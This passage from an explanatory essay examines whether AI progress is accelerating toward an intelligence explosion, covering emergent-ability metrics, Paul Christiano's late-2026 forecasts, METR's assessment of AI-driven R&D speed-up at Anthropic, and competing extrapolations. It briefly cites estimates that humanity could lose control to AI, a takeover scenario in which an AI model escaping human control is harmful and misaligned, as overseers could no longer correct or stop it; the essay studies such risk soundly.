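The model improves steadily, but its score for completely correct answers stays near zero and then rises rapidly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became a smooth curve. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared on only two metrics, both of which give no partial credit.

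This argument explains many apparent jumps, but they can still be harmful. An all-or-nothing metric may be the right one for deciding when a system becomes useful, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Steady underlying progress helps people anticipate a jump only if someone measures it and knows roughly where the threshold is.

Later researchers found that the metric explained only part of the jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scores were continuous. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict when an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained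 the same small models many times from different random starting points. Some runs learned a skill and others failed, and the chance of success changed gradually with size. Since developers usually train only one model of each size, part of an apparent jump could be luck.

### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He was happy with many of his earlier forecasts, but said his most obvious mistake had been about speed, because "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

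BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued the advances AI brought to mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way, though he acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on computing power. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports another of his examples, a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. By the time of the lecture, AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

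A decade of results in one month would be a jump by AI Impacts' standard. But an incomplete proof doesn't count as a result, and a client rejects a nearly finished job, so both examples may be threshold effects of the kind Schaeffer described. Christiano also cited data from METR and Anthropic that were consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling over the past six to twelve months. This is more direct evidence for a takeoff because it concerns the rate of progress, though a faster rate is not a jump.

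Between September and November, Christiano raised his odds of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. His estimate of the risk that humanity loses control to AI within a year also rose, from 4% in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) to about 10% in November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the first of his lectures, he said that recent months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something very bad happened (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

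He has openly changed his mind about when powerful AI will arrive, and he now seems to expect a faster takeoff too. In 2018, he expected years to pass between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI. In his September statement, he wrote that the six months after full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer. That would be at least 18 times the average pace of those years, and he believes this progress would produce superintelligence. A six-month transition would be sudden in the ordinary sense, regardless of how fast world output grows.

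He still describes a continuous process, in which recursive self-improvement gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research and doesn't depend on one missing insight. His 2018 view that weaker AI would already have transformed the world economy looks doubtful, because world output was still growing by roughly 3% a year in 2026. If superintelligence arrived within a year, it would almost certainly come before any four-year doubling in world output, and his old forecast could come true only if the economy then took some time to respond. He gives that scenario a one-in-three chance, so the original forecast could still prove correct, but he no longer expects many years of warning.

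## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

Christiano thinks the pace of AI progress may have doubled. The most detailed evidence that it has comes from inside Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff in the autumn of 2026. Most earlier measurements showed only how fast AI was improving, but METR also tried to find out how much of any change in pace came from AI itself. METR published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

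### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff worked on the assessment for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also held about 15 interviews.

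The main result is that Anthropic's models have gained points on the AECI, the company's version of the ECI, 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace was close to the public trend of 14 points a year, the METR time horizon of its models would now double in a little over two months instead of about four.

METR is less sure of the true figure than this interval suggests. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they are less certain about broader work. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, which could make the acceleration look too large. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20%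 higher than recorded, the estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.6. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly AI's practical effects were growing.

A ratio like this also depends on when the faster period begins. In April 2026, when the latest model with a score was Claude Mythos Preview, growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster period started at Claude Opus 4.5. If it started one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth was 4.28 times as fast, because the later trend then covered only two months. METR had more models to work with. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

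Those models are also why the estimate kept rising. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Haiku 5.5's because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). All three numbers lie within METR's interval, so they could be estimates of the same pace from different amounts of data rather than signs of a further acceleration.

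### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Anthropic, the aim was to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, as some of them did.

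Outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9 without the scores of the unreleased models, although that will become easier if Anthropic releases those models. Checking why progress sped up is harder, because METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted, as is much of the evidence behind its conclusions about risk. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. Readers who saw all the evidence might still disagree about the cause.

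METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff, though it relies on the company's cooperation. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it might have wanted investors, though perhaps not regulators, to hear that its research was speeding up.

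Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to state exactly by how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

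### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes the result more surprising. Much of AI's progress comes from training compute, so if compute kept growing at its old rate, the other sources of progress together must have sped up by more than overall progress did.

On the middle estimates, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If software already improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, it has to become 2.7 times as fast. Either speedup would be a large change for a research organisation in one year.

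METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks this is too high, because researchers also need R&D compute, the computing power that runs their experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much R&D compute contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments as well. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

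pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If R&D compute had stayed on its old trend, Anthropic would have needed 6 to 10 times its expected research labour to make software progress 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, 2.7 to 3.5 times as much of each would have been enough. In that case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up in logarithmic terms. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% puts AI's share of the speed-up at 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half.

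Tadepalli reasons from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic's records would show whether it did that. If he is right, the loop is weaker than it seems in one important respect. A software intelligence explosion has to work with the chips a company already has, and an acceleration that needs three times as many chips for experiments can't repeat every few months, because someone has to build them. He therefore thinks his result supports regulation that restricts R&D compute.

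The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also depends on how much of the increase in pace it caused. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have gone 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI caused half of the increase, the figure is about 1.3. Anthropic had said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's central estimates are consistent with that.

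After reading a private version of the same report, METR nevertheless concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

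### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several figures on how much of their research AI does, and each figure measures something different.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024 | code that contributors merge into the company's software |
| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | share of AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
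| Anthropic | about 12-fold in October 2026 | how much more productive staff say the best internal model makes them |
| OpenAI | an "automated research intern" in September 2026 | a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days, under human direction |

Although the code figure is the easiest to count, it is the hardest to interpret, because programmers can write a lot of code without learning much. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as useful as it was before 2025 and applies several standard economic models. He finds that, under this assumption, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

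A simple calculation shows why a factor of about two is unsurprising. Suppose coding and other work combine to produce research in the same way that labour and compute combine in Greenblatt's formula. If coding has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code produces 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. With a weight of one-half, it produces 2.8 times as much. If half of the new code is padding, these figures fall to 1.6 and 2. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

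Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't translate directly into speed. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest exactly as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up has to come from help with the work that people still lead. Staff interviewed by METR likewise said that AI mainly accelerates research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic also acknowledges that using its own models to rate who was leading is a weakness of the 26% figure.

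The 12-fold figure comes from informal staff polls on Slack. A few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people estimate such effects badly. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

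Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain for Mythos Preview, but it isn't clear what respondents mean by "four times as productive". The straightforward interpretation, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost its AI tools but every technical employee somehow worked four hours for each hour that passed. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour with the usual R&D compute makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and twelve times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast. But respondents may instead be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, many of which they would never have bothered to do by hand. Those tasks add less than the time they would take by hand suggests.

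Reaching the milestone of an AI intern doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become. OpenAI itself says that people still set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed someone to step in. Its next goal is to have an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028.

### Naam's case after the METR report

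Naam made his case against an imminent intelligence explosion in September, two months before METR published its report. The report weakens some parts of his case much more than others.

Naam's claim that progress was steady fits the public data, including the straight-line trend in the ECI, but not METR's finding about Anthropic. The AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, attributes the difference to the company's unreleased models. This explanation can be checked once those models are released. If a company starts on the public trend line and then improves 1.9 times as fast for a year, its best model ends up nearly 13 points above the line. Epoch AI's range for new records extends only about 5 points either side of the line, so such a model would stand out as soon as Epoch AI could test it. If Anthropic releases its autumn models and they score close to the trend, Naam will have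 been right about the pace and the AECI will look like a poor guide. That result would be less conclusive if Anthropic started well below the line.

METR found little important research that AI had done by itself, which partly supports Naam's claim that AI automates only short pieces of research. Naam treats this as a sign that the feedback loop is weak, but METR's results suggest that AI can speed up research considerably while people still lead most of it.

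Of Naam's claims, the most important for whether a takeoff is plausible is that each increase in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and it is the one on which METR has the least public evidence. The staff polls are evidence against it, since the reported gain doubled from one generation of models to a later one. Even taken at face value, though, the polls don't show a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that such a loop would need each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. If reported productivity doubled over ten points, which take a little over four months at Anthropic's new pace, it rose by about 7% per point, less than half of what the loop would need. Both percentages are rough, and the calculation takes the staff's answers much more seriously than METR does. Garicano and Imas also found that each unit of progress takes more resources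 than the last, which is another reason to doubt that the loop already sustains itself.

Sceptics can also point out that a total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts is growing at a faster rate than before. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold. If Anthropic keeps to its own trend, that rate will stop rising once Anthropic dominates the total, so only growth above tenfold would be a true acceleration.

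Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Zvi found the result grim but unsurprising, and was more surprised that METR's team had not expected it. Tadepalli accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but disputed the cause.

### A one-off speed-up or the start of an explosion

The doubling is evidence for feedback, because an intelligence explosion would look much less likely if everyone at Anthropic had AI tools and progress had stayed at its old pace. AI helps to build better AI, and by METR's estimate it already helps a lot. But for an explosion, the better AI must then raise the pace again.

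The doubling might have a one-time cause. Programmers can switch from typing code to supervising agents, but once everyone has switched, there is no more to gain from switching. Claude Mythos Preview might also have been a one-time improvement. The table compares three ways progress could continue, measured in years of progress at the pre-October 2025 pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
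|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up fades (pace 2, then 1.5, then 1.25) | 2 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| The speed-up happens once (pace stays at 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The speed-up feeds on itself (pace 2, then 4, then 8) | 2 | 6 | 14 |

By October 2026 Anthropic had completed only the first year, in which the three cases are identical. The course of progress within that year could in principle tell them apart, but the difference would be hard to detect. Suppose one company's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, while another's climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times. Both would average 1.9 over the year, but the second would now be improving at 2.8 times its old pace and apparently still accelerating. Yet halfway through the year, their models would have differed by only about three points on the index, less than the ordinary scatter between one model and the next. METR remarked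 that some growth rates had recently risen further, which slightly favours the steady climb, but the public can't see which rates those were.

METR also found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. It still thinks the lack of visible limits creates a significant risk of faster acceleration.

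A bottleneck can be hard to detect when research has doubled in speed but severe by the time it has quadrupled. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the speed of research with a fixed amount of computing power takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0, and a little over 5 times if ρ is −0.4. No company could tell from its own records which case it was in. Doubling the speed again takes 16 times the original labour in the first case and about 117 times in the second. A company in the second case would notice nothing unusual in the first year, then find that adding a huge number of AI researchers achieved surprisingly little.

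### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. He estimates that Claude will lead the company's internal research in mid-2027, and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the share rises in a straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. If it instead follows an S-curve through the same two points, like the curves that describe benchmark scores, it reaches 92% in February 2027 and 99% by that summer.

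Two points can't show whether a straight line or an S-curve is right, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the part before it. Kurzweil complained that people project progress in a straight line, and doing so here may repeat that error. But projecting an S-curve requires assuming that nothing will get in the way.

Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that this could fail if the estimates are wrong, a bottleneck appears, or governments or the companies themselves stop the work. He also places Anthropic's acceleration several months ahead of the timetable in "AI 2027", although the team behind it had earlier found that progress was slower than the timetable predicted. Christiano's forecast is also short, with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

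According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, far below METR's figure of 1.9. But if Greenblatt meant only the part due to AI, and Tadepalli is right about its size, the true figure is about 1.3 and the forecast was nearly correct.

AI researchers as a group have expected automation to come much later, but have been fairly open to the idea that an intelligence explosion could follow. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, twenty years after Todd's date for nearly full automation of research at Anthropic. Grace's team also asked some of them about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years.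 A majority of those asked thought the argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong.
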